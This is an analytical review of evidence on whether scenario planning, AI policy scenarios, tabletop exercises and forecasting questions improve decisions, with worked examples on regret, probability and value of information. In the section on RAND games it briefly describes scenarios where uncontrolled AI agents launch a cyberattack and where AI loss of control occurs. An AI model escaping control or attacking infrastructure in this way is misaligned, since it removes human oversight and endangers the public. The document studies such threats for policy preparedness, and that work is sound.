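| Second least flexible | 15% | 15% |
| Second most flexible | 12% | 23% |
| Set aside funds (most flexible) | 7% | 11% |

A shift of 15 percentage points away from the least flexible strategy is substantial, but it is less certain than the reported significance tests imply. Those tests treat the 351 recommendations as independent, but 27 people made 13 each, so one expert who came to like flexibility could have changed a dozen answers. The questionnaire also pointed out which strategies were more flexible, and after a day of hearing about four different futures, participants could probably guess which answer the organisers hoped for.

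Flexibility also costs money, so choosing it more often is not always an improvement. Suppose waiting to choose the site of a port terminal adds $10 million to the price but avoids wasting $40 million if trade moves elsewhere. Waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of trade moving is above 25%. The workshop helped the experts if they had been underestimating that chance, but if they had already judged it correctly, it may have persuaded them to pay for flexibility they didn't need.

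A more recent experiment avoids some of these problems because it measured what people did. In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, Healey and Hodgkinson (2024) had participants play a business strategy game over many rounds. Players could succeed only by abandoning a strategy that had worked earlier. Those who analysed multiple scenarios were more likely to adapt, apparently because the exercise helped them believe in a new strategy. The size of the benefit depended on how well they had done before.

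This is probably the best evidence that scenario work can improve choices, though it comes from a laboratory. The researchers also designed the game so that changing strategy was the right choice. Real managers sometimes face a temporary setback and would do better to keep their strategy, so a fair test of judgement would include games of both kinds. If scenario work made players switch in both, it would have made them more inclined to change strategy without improving their judgement of when to do so.

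### Why detailed stories can mislead

Extra details make a story less likely to come true, but they also make it easier to imagine. A scenario might describe hospitals that buy an AI system to read scans, dismiss the staff who used to read them, suffer a system failure, build up a long backlog and face a public inquiry. If each of these five steps has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A reader who considers one step at a time finds nothing improbable and may conclude that the whole story is about 80% likely.

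The simpler claim that hospitals will face a public inquiry over AI covers this story and every other route to an inquiry, such as a leak of patients' records, so it can't be less likely than the story. If the other routes add 12 percentage points, the simpler claim's probability is 45%. Yet people often judge the detailed version more likely because they can picture how it would happen. Psychologists call this mistake the *conjunction fallacy*.

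Schoemaker thought that scenario planning might work partly by exploiting this fallacy. Overconfident people give too little weight to unfamiliar futures, and a vivid story can offset this by making those futures seem more likely.

When a story raises a participant's estimate of an event's probability, whether her judgement has improved depends on how likely the event is. If a manager gives a 2% chance to an event that deserves 15%, a story that raises her estimate to 20% brings it closer to the right value, but if 2% was about right, the same story has made her estimate ten times too high. The facilitator usually doesn't know which case applies, so an evaluator shouldn't treat a higher probability as evidence of learning.

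An evaluator can test for the fallacy by randomly splitting participants into two halves after the workshop. One half estimates the probability of the detailed story, and the other estimates the probability of its final outcome by any route. If the first half gives clearly higher estimates, the story has distorted the group's judgement. This distortion matters more if the ministry plans to use the probabilities to set a budget than if it only wants to rehearse its response to a failure.

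### Which part of the workshop matters

Gökmen (2022), in *Scenario Planning Effectiveness, Creativity and the Shipping Industry*, reviewed the research on effectiveness and found support for several of the intended effects, but also some undesirable ones. He concluded that scenario planning may not suit everyone or every situation. An organiser would therefore want to know when it works and which part produces the effects. A typical workshop includes reading, argument, outside speakers, several stories and a day away from the office, any of which might alone change a participant's mind.

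Frith and Tapinos approached this problem with a *realist synthesis*, a kind of literature review used to identify which feature of a programme causes which outcome, and under which conditions. Reviewers describe each causal chain in terms of a context, a mechanism and an outcome. A standard example is security cameras in a car park. The cameras may reduce theft because thieves fear arrest, or because the cameras remind drivers to lock their cars. In a town where drivers always lock their cars, the cameras can reduce theft only by making thieves fear arrest.

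Frith and Tapinos first extracted six contexts and ten mechanisms from four publications on the outcomes of scenario planning. They then searched the wider literature and drew on three workshops that Frith had run in England's National Health Service. Their final list has eight contexts and fifteen mechanisms.

Scenario work can change participants' judgement partly because people who consider several scenarios don't have to defend a single view of the future. They can raise awkward possibilities without dividing the team, and may come to see more futures as plausible. But this works only if people feel safe to disagree. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* (Wright, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2008) compares an intervention that produced little benefit with a successful one at another organisation. The facilitators attributed much of the failure to the chief executive's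 relationship with her senior managers. Two organisations differ in too many ways for such a comparison to show that this relationship was the cause, but it gives researchers a specific hypothesis to test.

Frith and Tapinos think that perhaps only four of the mechanisms are intrinsic to scenario planning: memorable stories, contrasts between scenarios, the conjunction fallacy and the exploration of consequences. Organisations can get the others, such as better conversation and advice from outsiders, through other planning methods. So if researchers compare a scenario workshop with no workshop, they can't tell whether the scenarios helped or a day of careful discussion would have done just as well. The comparison group should spend the same time on the same problem, with the same facilitator but without scenarios.

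The synthesis is more useful for suggesting explanations than for confirming them. Many of its sources are practitioners' accounts, and the questionnaire from Frith's own workshops asked participants how far they agreed with statements such as one that the contrasting scenarios had broadened their view of what was plausible. One health service group used ready-made scenarios, although the literature generally recommends that participants build their own. The group's members said they didn't think building their own would have been more valuable, but they had nothing to compare the experience with.

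Eight contexts and fifteen mechanisms also give 120 possible pairs, so a defender of the method can nearly always blame a failure on some missing condition. Researchers can avoid this by naming a pair in advance and testing it. For example, they could predict that building scenarios changes people's minds more than reading them does, but only where managers tolerate dissent.

Existing studies can't show whether building scenarios changes people's judgement more than reading them does. In Crawford's review, the studies of building scenarios mostly involved professionals at their workplaces, with a facilitator, while the studies of reading finished scenarios mostly involved students in a laboratory, without one. If the professionals changed their minds more, the cause might be their experience, the setting, the facilitator or the work of building the scenarios. A researcher could isolate the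 effect of building scenarios by randomly assigning similar people to build or read them, with a facilitator for both groups.

### After the workshop

Scenario work can change some judgements within hours, but researchers have hardly studied whether the changes last. Phadnis and colleagues collected participants' final answers on the day of the workshop, and they list the duration of the effect as a question for future research. Haeffner and colleagues, in a study described by Crawford, followed up later, but no more than two weeks after the final workshop. Frith and Tapinos found few longitudinal studies of scenario planning, and note that research on other one-off strategy events has found limited benefits. Companies such as Shell use scenarios continually, which may have a different effect from a single workshop, but nobody has established this in a controlled study.

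A decision can outlast the change of mind that led to it. *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, by Phadnis and two colleagues in MIT Sloan Management Review, retells the case of a credit union whose only corporate sponsor was the energy company Enron. After considering scenarios in which they couldn't depend on Enron for growth, its managers reduced their reliance on it. The credit union survived Enron's collapse in 2001, and would have done so even if the managers had forgotten the scenarios by then. However, people retell this case because it ended well, and we can't tell from it how many credit unions found other sponsors without using scenarios, or how many spent money preparing for collapses that never came.

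A large organisation could study lasting effects cheaply by delaying some of its workshops. It could randomly choose ten of twenty teams for a workshop in January and hold the workshop for the other ten in July, so every team would still get one. Just before the July workshops, researchers would ask all twenty teams for probabilities and confidence ranges. If the two groups' answers differed by more than chance would explain, the difference would be an effect that had lasted six months. The researchers should also compare the plans and budgets that the two groups approved in the meantime.

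## Whether AI scenarios and tabletop games help to test policies

Many organisers of AI scenarios say they want governments to *stress-test* policies, which means checking whether a policy would still work if AI developed differently from what officials expect. They say they aren't trying to predict anything. Since the scenarios needn't come true, evidence that they help has to come from what people did with their policies after testing them.

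### How a stress test works

A policy can be stress-tested only if it is specific enough to fail. "Make hospital AI safe" can't fail in any scenario because it doesn't require anyone to do anything specific. Suppose the imaginary health ministry is choosing between two policies on AI systems that read scans. Under a *staffing rule*, every hospital must keep enough people to read scans without AI. Under *free choice*, hospitals may let those people go and spend the savings on more AI.

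The ministry then picks two uncertainties that it can't control and that would affect the policies: whether the systems improve slowly or fast, and whether serious failures are rare or common. Combining them gives four futures. For each future, officials work out what hospitals, staff and suppliers would do under each policy and estimate the policy's net benefit compared with today. They also calculate each policy's *regret*, which is how far its net benefit falls short of the better policy's in that future. The figures below are invented and are in millions of pounds a year.

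| Future | Staffing rule | Free choice | Regret: staffing rule | Regret: free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress, rare failures | 20 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Slow progress, common failures | 30 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Fast progress, rare failures | 10 | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| Fast progress, common failures | 40 | −40 | 0 | 80 |

If the four futures are equally likely, free choice has a higher expected result than the staffing rule (30 against 25) and a smaller maximum regret (80 against 90). But it loses 40 in the worst case, while the staffing rule always gains at least 10. A ministry might reasonably go by the expected result if it can absorb a bad year, and by the worst case if it can't.

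Only the expected result depends on probabilities, and a rough estimate is often enough. If the other three futures stay equally likely, the staffing rule has the better expected result when the chance of fast progress with common failures is above about 29%. The ministry therefore only needs to know whether the chance is above or below that level.

The table may also help officials find a better policy. Free choice does badly in only one future, so officials could let hospitals cut staff while paying for a regional reserve of people who can read scans in an emergency. If this policy scored 30, 25, 85 and 20 in the four futures, its expected result would be 40, its worst case 20 and its largest regret 20, which beats both original policies on all three measures. People other than the officials who thought of the reserve should also score it.

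Combining the uncertainties, as the ministry did, matters because free choice averages 30 under both slow and fast progress. An official who looked only at speed would conclude that it made no difference. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, warns about such combination effects. It describes a study of EU competition law in which Hua and Belfield assessed the law against each factor separately, because the factors could combine in 486 ways, too many to work through. That method could miss a policy that fails only when two things happen together.

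### Who chooses the futures

Suppose the ministry had omitted the future with fast progress and rare failures from the table, perhaps because it seemed to need no planning. The staffing rule would then win on every measure, with an expected result of 30 against about 7. The organisers would have decided the result by their choice of futures, before anyone tested a policy. This is a serious objection to scenario exercises, and it can be raised against two well-known sets of AI scenarios.

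The UK's Government Office for Science wrote five scenarios quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. It consulted more than 70 experts for these and a companion paper on risks. The scenarios range from one with highly capable, unpredictable open source models to one in which AI disappoints investors. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) states that the scenarios aren't predictions and that policymakers should use them to see how different policies perform in each. It also recommends testing plans against sudden shocks, and starting from a future the government wants and working backwards to the steps that would lead there.

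GO-Science left out any UK policy that might shape AI, and it deliberately included no largely benign scenario. It explains that officials need room to test their own ideas, and that most of the experts it consulted thought governments would have to act. Leaving out policy makes sense, because officials can't see what a new law would add if the scenario already includes it. But this doesn't justify leaving out benign scenarios. AI might prove easy to make safe whatever the UK does, and an expensive safety rule would then waste money. GO-Science acknowledges that a better future is plausible and briefly describes one, but officials who test a rule only against the five scenarios will tend to underestimate what it could cost them.

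GO-Science scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on five uncertainties, including how accessible and how safe AI systems are.

| Scenario | Access | Safety | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Both of the GO-Science scenarios with open access have unsafe systems, and all three with restricted access have fairly safe ones. An official who used them to test a ban on powerful open models would probably find that the ban looks good, but couldn't tell whether openness or poor safety had caused the harm. To separate the two, the official would need a scenario with safe open systems and another with unsafe closed ones. GO-Science also lists stronger international collaboration among the policies that governments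 are unlikely to regret, but no scenario scores above 3 for cooperation. The scenarios therefore show problems that arise when countries don't cooperate, but don't test the extent to which cooperation would solve them.

The choice of scenarios may also have affected what the public said about AI. GO-Science commissioned a research company to discuss the five scenarios with members of the public, who put safety ahead of capability and found risks easier to imagine than opportunities. That may be how people generally feel about AI, but the participants had just discussed five futures that GO-Science had designed to be difficult.

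*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, contains five scenarios with two endings each, so that policymakers can test policies against ten futures. It groups the scenarios by whether AI research automates itself quickly or progress stays gradual, and by whether one developer dominates or several compete. In "A bright winter", for example, progress stalls and AI becomes a cheap, ordinary tool. In "Decentralised mayhem", somebody removes the safeguards from a freely available model and a wave of automated hacking follows.

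Those two axes simplify a longer process. The team began with 25 factors and kept nine. Each factor, such as a binding international agreement on AI safety, either happens or doesn't, so there are 2⁹, or 512, possible combinations. The team discarded combinations it thought inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, then grouped the rest into about ten stories.

These exclusions include futures in which powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. The Centre for Future Generations says it left out this possibility "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse was more relevant to policy and it wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. Excluding this one pairing of two factors removes 128 of the 512 combinations. Open models do little harm in "A bright winter", but they are mostly older or smaller ones. GO-Science's scenarios have the same gap, so a restriction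 on powerful open models would look better than it should in both sets.

The team also ruled out an arms race between the US and China without automated AI research, reasoning that governments wouldn't treat AI as a security priority without the rapid gains that automation brings. This reasoning is more doubtful, because governments could start racing when they expect automation, years before anybody achieves it. Without a scenario for such a race, users can't test policies for calming it early on.

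The Centre answers the objection by saying that it published its reasons and asked outsiders to challenge them. Its 20 experts came from universities, civil society and government, and it excluded people with direct industry affiliations. The team had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but after the experts' feedback it added an ending in which the rivalry continues for years without open conflict. The Centre also concedes that people differ about what is plausible.

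This answer is good but incomplete. An official who knows about a future the scenarios omit can add it, but consulting experts is a weaker safeguard if they think alike. The Centre's experts included Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project, and the Centre used compute projections from *AI 2027* to set upper limits for its own estimates. Passing in both projects' scenarios is therefore less reassuring than passing two independent tests.

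How organisers handle probability also influences the result. The Centre decided against giving its scenarios likelihoods because it wanted readers to concentrate on the choices in each. Yet one of its main conclusions is that futures without major disruption are unlikely. Convergence Analysis explains that likelihoods matter because few strategies work in every scenario, so policymakers usually have to decide which scenarios are more likely. It suggests using scenarios to identify the questions that forecasters should answer. In the hospital example, the question would be whether common failures and fast progress have more than a 29% chance of occurring together.

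### Asking for one plausible story

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends that anyone proposing a policy write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each point, the writer asks what happens next and whether every government and company has already done whatever best serves its interests. If the story works only because China ignores an obvious opportunity, for example, the proposal has a hidden weakness.

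The project's team gives an example from drafting a scenario about how the US should act. They wanted the US and China in the scenario to agree to pause AI development before either had built an AI that could outperform the best programmers. Each country would need to check that the other was keeping its word, but much of the technology for checking didn't exist, so the team went back and added a crash programme to develop it. They say that writing this out changed their current policy priorities.

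This is one of the few reports that stress-testing AI policy changed anyone's recommendations, but the people who changed theirs had also invented the test. An outsider could check the claim by comparing the project's recommendations from before and after it wrote the scenario. The evidence would be stronger if a ministry that doubted the method had used it and then dropped a proposal.

The project also applies the method to making AI companies legally liable for harm. In the *AI 2027* scenario, a company must choose between running an AI it may not be able to control and letting a Chinese rival overtake it, and liability has little effect on that choice. Supporters of liability might reply that they are worried about criminals misusing AI, in which case courts could still make companies pay. The project accepts this reply and considers it an advantage of the method that the two sides would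 then be arguing about which future is more likely.

The project acknowledges that one story in which a policy helps is weak evidence for the policy. Suppose a policy brings a benefit of 50 in a future with a 2% chance and does harm of 2 in every other future. It passes the test because there is a plausible story in which it helps, but its expected result is about −1. For policies that make only a modest difference, the project suggests asking how likely the story is and how contrived its events had to be for the policy to help.

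Failure is more informative, though it may only mean that the writer lacked imagination. The test also depends heavily on predicting how other people will react. One reader objected that some leaders act on pride or whim, so a story in which everyone follows their interests could be badly wrong. The project allows irrational behaviour if the writer gives a reason for it.

The objection about who chooses the futures is even stronger here, because the person proposing a policy also writes the story. The project encourages outsiders to ask awkward "what if" questions and warns that writers can become too attached to one scenario. A stricter version would have an opponent write the most plausible story in which the policy does harm. Neutral readers could then compare the two stories without knowing who wrote which.

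### What players learn in tabletop games

In a tabletop game, other people decide how the rest of the world reacts, which makes it harder for a policy's supporters to assume that everyone will cooperate. The AI Futures Project values its own game partly for this reason.

RAND, an American research organisation, has produced some of the most detailed public accounts of such games. Players usually act as senior US officials advising the president on an AI crisis. A game lasts two hours and needs no preparation. RAND researcher Rich Girven writes that "the goal is not prediction but preparedness". He counts 52 runs of nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of play. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that the number of simulations has since reached the hundreds. These figures measure effort, but they do not show whether players learned anything.

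*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) explains how RAND gets findings from a game. In four runs of the game, players responded to a huge cyberattack from an unknown source. A week later in the story, they learned that the attackers were AI agents that no one controlled. Notetakers recorded the discussion, and analysts then identified the questions that players' decisions depended on and the capabilities and plans that players wanted. The analysts included needs that a discussion only implied, which left them some room to interpret what players had meant.

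Smith and colleagues report no survey of players' views before or after the game and no comparison group. This isn't a failure by their own standard, because they weren't mainly trying to change players' minds. The findings represent the views of more analysts than government officials. Across the four runs, analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled 33 of the 50 places, and current or former officials filled the other 17, 11 of them in the same run.

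The researchers could still use a comparison group to find out whether playing the game added anything. They could ask similar experts, each working alone, to read a one-page description of the attack and spend half an hour listing what the government would need. If these experts named most of the same capabilities, RAND could have used this exercise instead and saved the players an hour and a half. The game would have been worth running if the players noticed problems that the comparison group missed.

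There is some sign that the game helped players test policies. Players realised that the best responses to different attackers were incompatible. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for aggression around Taiwan, but if an AI was acting on its own, they needed China's help to contain it. They then looked for measures worth taking whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. This was a small-scale stress test, using several possible attackers instead of several futures. Experts might have reached the same conclusion from a written description, but they would have been more likely to consider each attacker separately.

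RAND's reports from 2026 cover more games. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants. *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* combines observations from 26 games, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* does the same for 17 games held or set in Europe. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven more. RAND says its findings come from player feedback. This is evidence of what players thought a government would need, and they could be wrong about that however many games they played.

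The players' requests also tend to follow closely from the crisis that the organisers gave them.

| Game | Crisis in the scenario | What players asked for or struggled with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | A US company claims that it has already built human-level AI | Credible technical verification | Girven |
| Robot Insurgency | A cyberattack comes from an unknown source | Faster ways to identify the attacker | Smith and colleagues |
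| Viral Uplift | An AI-generated virus escapes and causes a pandemic | Biological surveillance and early warning | Shenk and colleagues |
| Societal Warfare | China secretly stirs up unrest over AI | Identifying the attacker in time | RAND |

Players in each game wanted whatever would have solved that game's problem. Their answers are sensible, but priorities change with the scenario, so the answers can't show that biological surveillance deserves more money than technical verification. A finding that recurs in very different scenarios is stronger evidence. The need to identify the attacker came up in two of these four games, but the same organisation designed both and made the attacker hard to identify in each.

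Smith and colleagues at RAND have a better plan than most for testing policies. They plan to run the cyberattack scenario again with changes, for example by letting players identify the attacker quickly, or by assuming that the government has already protected critical infrastructure. They also want players to criticise plans written in advance. This would test whether the measures that players requested help. Suppose RAND gave a new capability to a random half of the groups. If independent judges then rated both halves' recommendations equally highly, players had probably overestimated the capability's value.

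Girven also says that his team is learning how the quality of decisions changes as technology accelerates. To support that claim, the researchers would need to measure decision quality independently of how the story ended, and randomly assign groups to faster and slower versions of the same crisis.

*Intelligence Rising* is an older game in which players act as governments and companies racing to develop AI. Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State universities designed it. According to a page about the game from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), the designers wanted decision makers to stress-test their assumptions and get a better sense of what gradual progress in AI could mean.

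Facilitators who had overseen 43 games over four years concluded that AI races are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial to avoiding catastrophe. They saw far more games than any player, so they were well placed to notice recurring behaviour. But we can't tell from watching games whether the games changed anyone's assumptions without a record of players' earlier views and a comparison group.

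Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) presented the simulations as validating the fear that competition will lead to reckless use of AI. A game about a race can't validate that fear, because its designers have already decided that there will be a race. It can show how people behave once they are in one, and perhaps which moves make it worse. The designers could learn more by varying the rules. If players still raced when they began with a working agreement and gained nothing by finishing first, the result would depend less on the design.

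### Evidence that anyone used the results

The most specific claim that a game affected a decision comes from the US Army. EIN Presswire's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, an article by the Army's public affairs office, says that a tabletop exercise with about 15 chief executives in September 2025 launched Project ARIA, which aims to supply AI to troops in the field, automate parts of budgeting and manage supply chains. But the Army was already keen to adopt AI quickly and might well have started something similar anyway. An evaluator would want to see what the Army had planned and budgeted for before September.

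The second exercise, in April 2026, would be easier to follow up. The head of Army Cyber Command said he came away with 19 items for reflection and improvement. Six months later, an evaluator could ask how many of the 19 the Army had acted on and how many it had already planned before the exercise. These exercises also had a narrower purpose than RAND's, since the Army wanted to find existing AI tools it could use soon.

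Other exercises have had close contact with government, which makes influence more likely but doesn't prove it. *AI National Security Scenarios* reports on a full-day exercise that CIGI, a Canadian think tank, held in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. Officials who help run an exercise encounter its ideas even if they never read the report. GO-Science works inside government and wrote its scenarios mainly for departments developing AI policy. One documented use of them influenced how people write scenarios rather than policy: the Centre for Future Generations, another scenario team, says their publication reinforced its choice of method.

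The Centre's account of its own scenarios describes how experts changed them, but it was written before policymakers could have used the finished versions, so it can't show whether any did. Smith and colleagues don't name any policy that an agency changed after the four cyberattack games, although some players were serving officials who could have been asked about this later.

Changing a policy may not make it more robust. The European Environment Agency's reviewers found no thorough test of whether scenarios make policies more robust, and the AI exercises haven't provided one. An organiser could run a fair test without waiting for a crisis by asking teams of officials to draft plans for the same AI problem and then revise them, giving scenarios to a randomly chosen half of the teams. A separate group would write new futures that none of the teams had seen, including some benign ones. Assessors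 who didn't know which teams had used scenarios would score how well every plan would work in those futures. If the scenarios had only taught teams to prepare for those particular stories, the plans of the teams that used them would score no better than the others.

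## How forecasting programmes choose their questions

After its stress test, the imaginary health ministry needed to find out only whether fast progress and common failures had more than about a 29% chance of occurring together. Most forecasting programmes start from a broad concern, such as whether AI will transform the economy, rather than from a decision like the ministry's. They then look for questions that somebody will later be able to answer. Those questions leave out part of the original concern, and accurate forecasts can't make up for that if the questions don't matter to anyone.

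### Turning a concern into a question

"Will AI transform the economy?" is hard to score because two people who disagreed could both look at the economy in 2030 and claim to have been right. To prevent this, the organiser picks one part of the economy, a quantity that should change if AI transforms that part, a source that will publish the quantity, and a date. The organiser also writes rules for *resolution*, the decision on what the correct answer was.

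Something can go missing at each step, as four of LEAP's questions show.

| Concern | What LEAP asked experts to forecast | What the answer leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Growth in US white-collar employment to the end of 2030 | How much of the change AI caused |
| AI at work | Share of US work hours that generative AI assists | Whether the help makes workers more productive |
| Investment | Private AI investment, as the website Our World in Data reports it | Companies' own research spending, public money and probably data centres |
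| Science | Whether AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | Breakthroughs on any other problem |

The median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% between January 2025 and December 2030, whereas it would grow by 6.8% if a recent trend continued. The gap of 4.8 percentage points could reflect expected job losses from AI, but also other causes, such as a recession. Murphy and colleagues say they didn't collect forecasts of AI's causal effect. Such forecasts would have been more useful to a labour ministry but much harder to resolve, since employment statistics don't record how many jobs there would have been without AI.

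The published figures can also change. Forecasters who answered the question about work hours saw a starting value of 2%, taken from an early version of an economics paper. A later version gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median forecast for 2030 was 18%, which is nine times the figure they saw but just over four times the revised midpoint.

Sometimes a forecast depends more on a question's resolution rules than on what the organisers wanted to know. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP paper, discusses whether an AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of 2027. The Clay Mathematics Institute decides whether somebody has solved one, and Mayland found that its rules require at least two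 years to pass after publication. An AI would have had to produce a solution by the end of 2025 for the answer to be yes, so he put the chance at only 2%.

In September 2026, OpenAI made a claim about the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026). Whatever mathematicians conclude about the claim, a solution published that month couldn't qualify before September 2028, so a reader who took a "no" for 2027 as evidence about AI's mathematical ability could be badly wrong.

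Mayland gave a 40% chance for 2030, about twice the median forecast in both groups, the experts and the other superforecasters. He thought the others might have paid less attention to an optimistic statement from the head of Google DeepMind, or more attention to the Clay Institute's rules. We can't tell from the numbers how much of the gap is a disagreement about AI.

Even careful organisers write questions that don't work. Murphy and colleagues dropped one about the use of AI in school lessons because many respondents had misunderstood it.

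Organisers lose less of the original concern if they ask several questions about it. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* recommends Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock's proposal to write scenarios first, then find clusters of questions whose answers would give early signs of which scenario was coming true. For the economy, a cluster might combine hours of AI use, output per worker and hiring in the occupations most exposed to AI. If hours of use rose sharply while output per worker stayed flat, people would be using AI heavily without transforming the economy, which a single question about use would not show.

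### How three programmes choose

LEAP's organisers want to summarise expert opinion and identify good forecasters. They group questions into five categories: what goes into AI (such as money and electricity), what AI can do, who uses it, how it affects society, and which of several broad scenarios comes closest to reality. They take ideas from research papers, policy reports, forecasting websites, public statements by leading AI figures, their own earlier studies, an academic advisory board and the panellists. They turn these ideas into questions with resolution rules.

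The organisers repeat some questions every year and ask others once, for example when a company releases a new model or a policy debate starts. They also use open questions to choose later ones. In the first survey they asked experts to describe the main cognitive limitations of AI. For the second survey they listed the common answers, such as poor long-term memory, and asked what share of the panel would consider each one serious in 2030. This made the question answerable, but also made it about the panel's future opinions instead of AI. LEAP's question about its three scenarios has a similar form, which led to a dispute over what the answers meant.

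Each monthly survey has only five or six questions, because the organisers want experts to finish in 30 to 40 minutes. They pay each expert about $167 per survey, so if all 339 answered, a single question would cost roughly $10,000 in expert payments alone. A poor question is therefore expensive. Yet the organisers' list of sources for questions doesn't include asking a particular policymaker which decision the answer would affect.

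The XPT's organisers, who were studying persuasion as well as accuracy, drew up a list of possible questions and asked specialists to comment. In *Conditional Trees*, a project run by the same institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) describe these consultations as relatively unstructured. They think the comments improved the list but didn't identify which questions would be most informative about the long-run risks.

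The annual AI forecasting survey has more modest aims. One of its organisers says it is meant to establish common knowledge about how fast AI is advancing compared with what people expected, and to identify who predicts most accurately, but not to produce forecasts of direct use for important decisions. Questions about benchmarks and revenue one year ahead suit these aims because they can be settled quickly and without argument. The organisers also ask when respondents expect human-level AI, so that they can compare a year's progress with people's longer-run views. The survey also takes little work. The organiser spent 18 hours setting up the 2026 edition and guessed that other people had spent 20 to 60 hours in total.

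The survey's questions are better suited to tracking progress than to finding good forecasters. Five of the first edition's eleven questions were about benchmarks, which tend to rise together. Someone who is optimistic about everything will do well on all five in a year of fast progress and badly on all five in a slow one, so the five answers are much weaker evidence of skill than answers to five unrelated questions would be. The organiser suspects that people have read too much into the high rankings of two well-known forecasters. Adding questions on unrelated subjects would help, but the survey would take longer to answer.

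### What an answer is worth to a decision maker

Decision theorists measure the usefulness of a question by its *value of information*, which is how much better a decision becomes, in expectation, if the decision maker learns the answer first:

Value of information = E[max over actions of expected utility given the answer] − max over actions of expected utility without the answer

The first term is the average result, over the possible answers, when the decision maker hears the answer and then takes the best action. In the second term, she has to choose one action without hearing it.

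Suppose the health ministry fears a failure of the AI systems that has a 5% chance of happening and would cost £100 million. It could prevent the loss by spending £10 million on a backup. Without further information, its expected loss without the backup is £5 million, which is less than the backup would cost, so it does nothing.

The ministry then considers waiting for the result of a safety test, which the systems have a 20% chance of failing. The risk of the disaster rises to 20% if they fail and falls to 1.25% if they pass, which keeps the average at 5%. After a fail, the ministry should buy the backup, because its £10 million price is less than the expected loss of £20 million. After a pass, it should do nothing and expect to lose £1.25 million. Its average cost is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1.25 = £3 million, so knowing the result saves it £2 million on average.

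Now suppose that a failed test would raise the risk only to 8%, and a pass would lower it to 4.25%. The ministry should do nothing in either case, because the expected loss stays below the backup's £10 million cost. Officials would revise their estimate of the risk, but the result would be worth nothing because they would make the same decision either way.

| Result of the safety test | Risk after failing | Risk after passing | Best choice after failing | Average cost | Value of information |
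|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong indicator | 20% | 1.25% | Buy the backup | £3 million | £2 million |
| Weak indicator | 8% | 4.25% | Do nothing | £5 million | £0 |

The value depends on the decision and its timing as well as the question. If the backup cost only £6 million, the ministry should buy it after a failed test even with the weak indicator, and knowing the result would be worth £400,000. If the ministry must decide about the backup in March but the test takes place in June, even the strong indicator is worth nothing. A forecast of the test result could arrive by March, but it would usually be worth less than the result itself because it would leave some doubt.

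A programme for the general public can't do this calculation for every reader, but it can at least name one plausible decision for each question and estimate which answers would change that decision.

### Questions that would change people's minds

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find better questions by asking people what would change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues call this method *conditional trees*. A conditional tree is a diagram that starts from a distant outcome, here human extinction caused by AI before 2100, and shows how much certain earlier events would raise or lower its probability.

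The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Each interviewee first gave a probability of extinction. The interviewer then usually asked for increasingly strong warning signs at three dates before 2100. Each sign had to be at least 10% likely, to rule out spectacular events that would almost certainly never happen. The researchers offered $1,000 for an interview that led to one of the most valuable questions.

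The researchers turned the interviewees' suggestions into 75 questions that could be resolved. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their estimate of the probability of extinction would change if it happened or didn't. The researchers ranked the questions by how much the answers would change the superforecasters' beliefs on average, and compared 13 of them with ten popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular questions. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

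The scores below show what share of the forecasters' uncertainty about extinction each answer would remove on average.

| Question | Origin | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and society responds ineffectively | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of money, votes or freedom of movement | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.68% |
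| Success in aligning superhuman AI | Website | 0.28% |
| A bet on whether AI will pass a demanding Turing test | Website | 0.27% |
| Restrictions on computing power | Website | 0.13% |

McCaslin and colleagues also call their measure "value of information", but it measures changes in belief instead of improvements in decisions. In the ministry's example, the weak safety test would remove about 1% of the ministry's uncertainty about the disaster (measured as entropy, as is usual in information theory). It would therefore rank above all the popular website questions, although it's worthless to the ministry. A programme that wants to improve decisions can't rely on this ranking alone.

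The evidence for the method is promising but limited. Only eight people made the comparison, and they made some of the forecasts in under a minute. The popular questions were also at a disadvantage because their writers hadn't designed them to be informative about extinction. And the scores depend on people correctly predicting how they would change their minds, which nobody can check until it is known whether the events happened.

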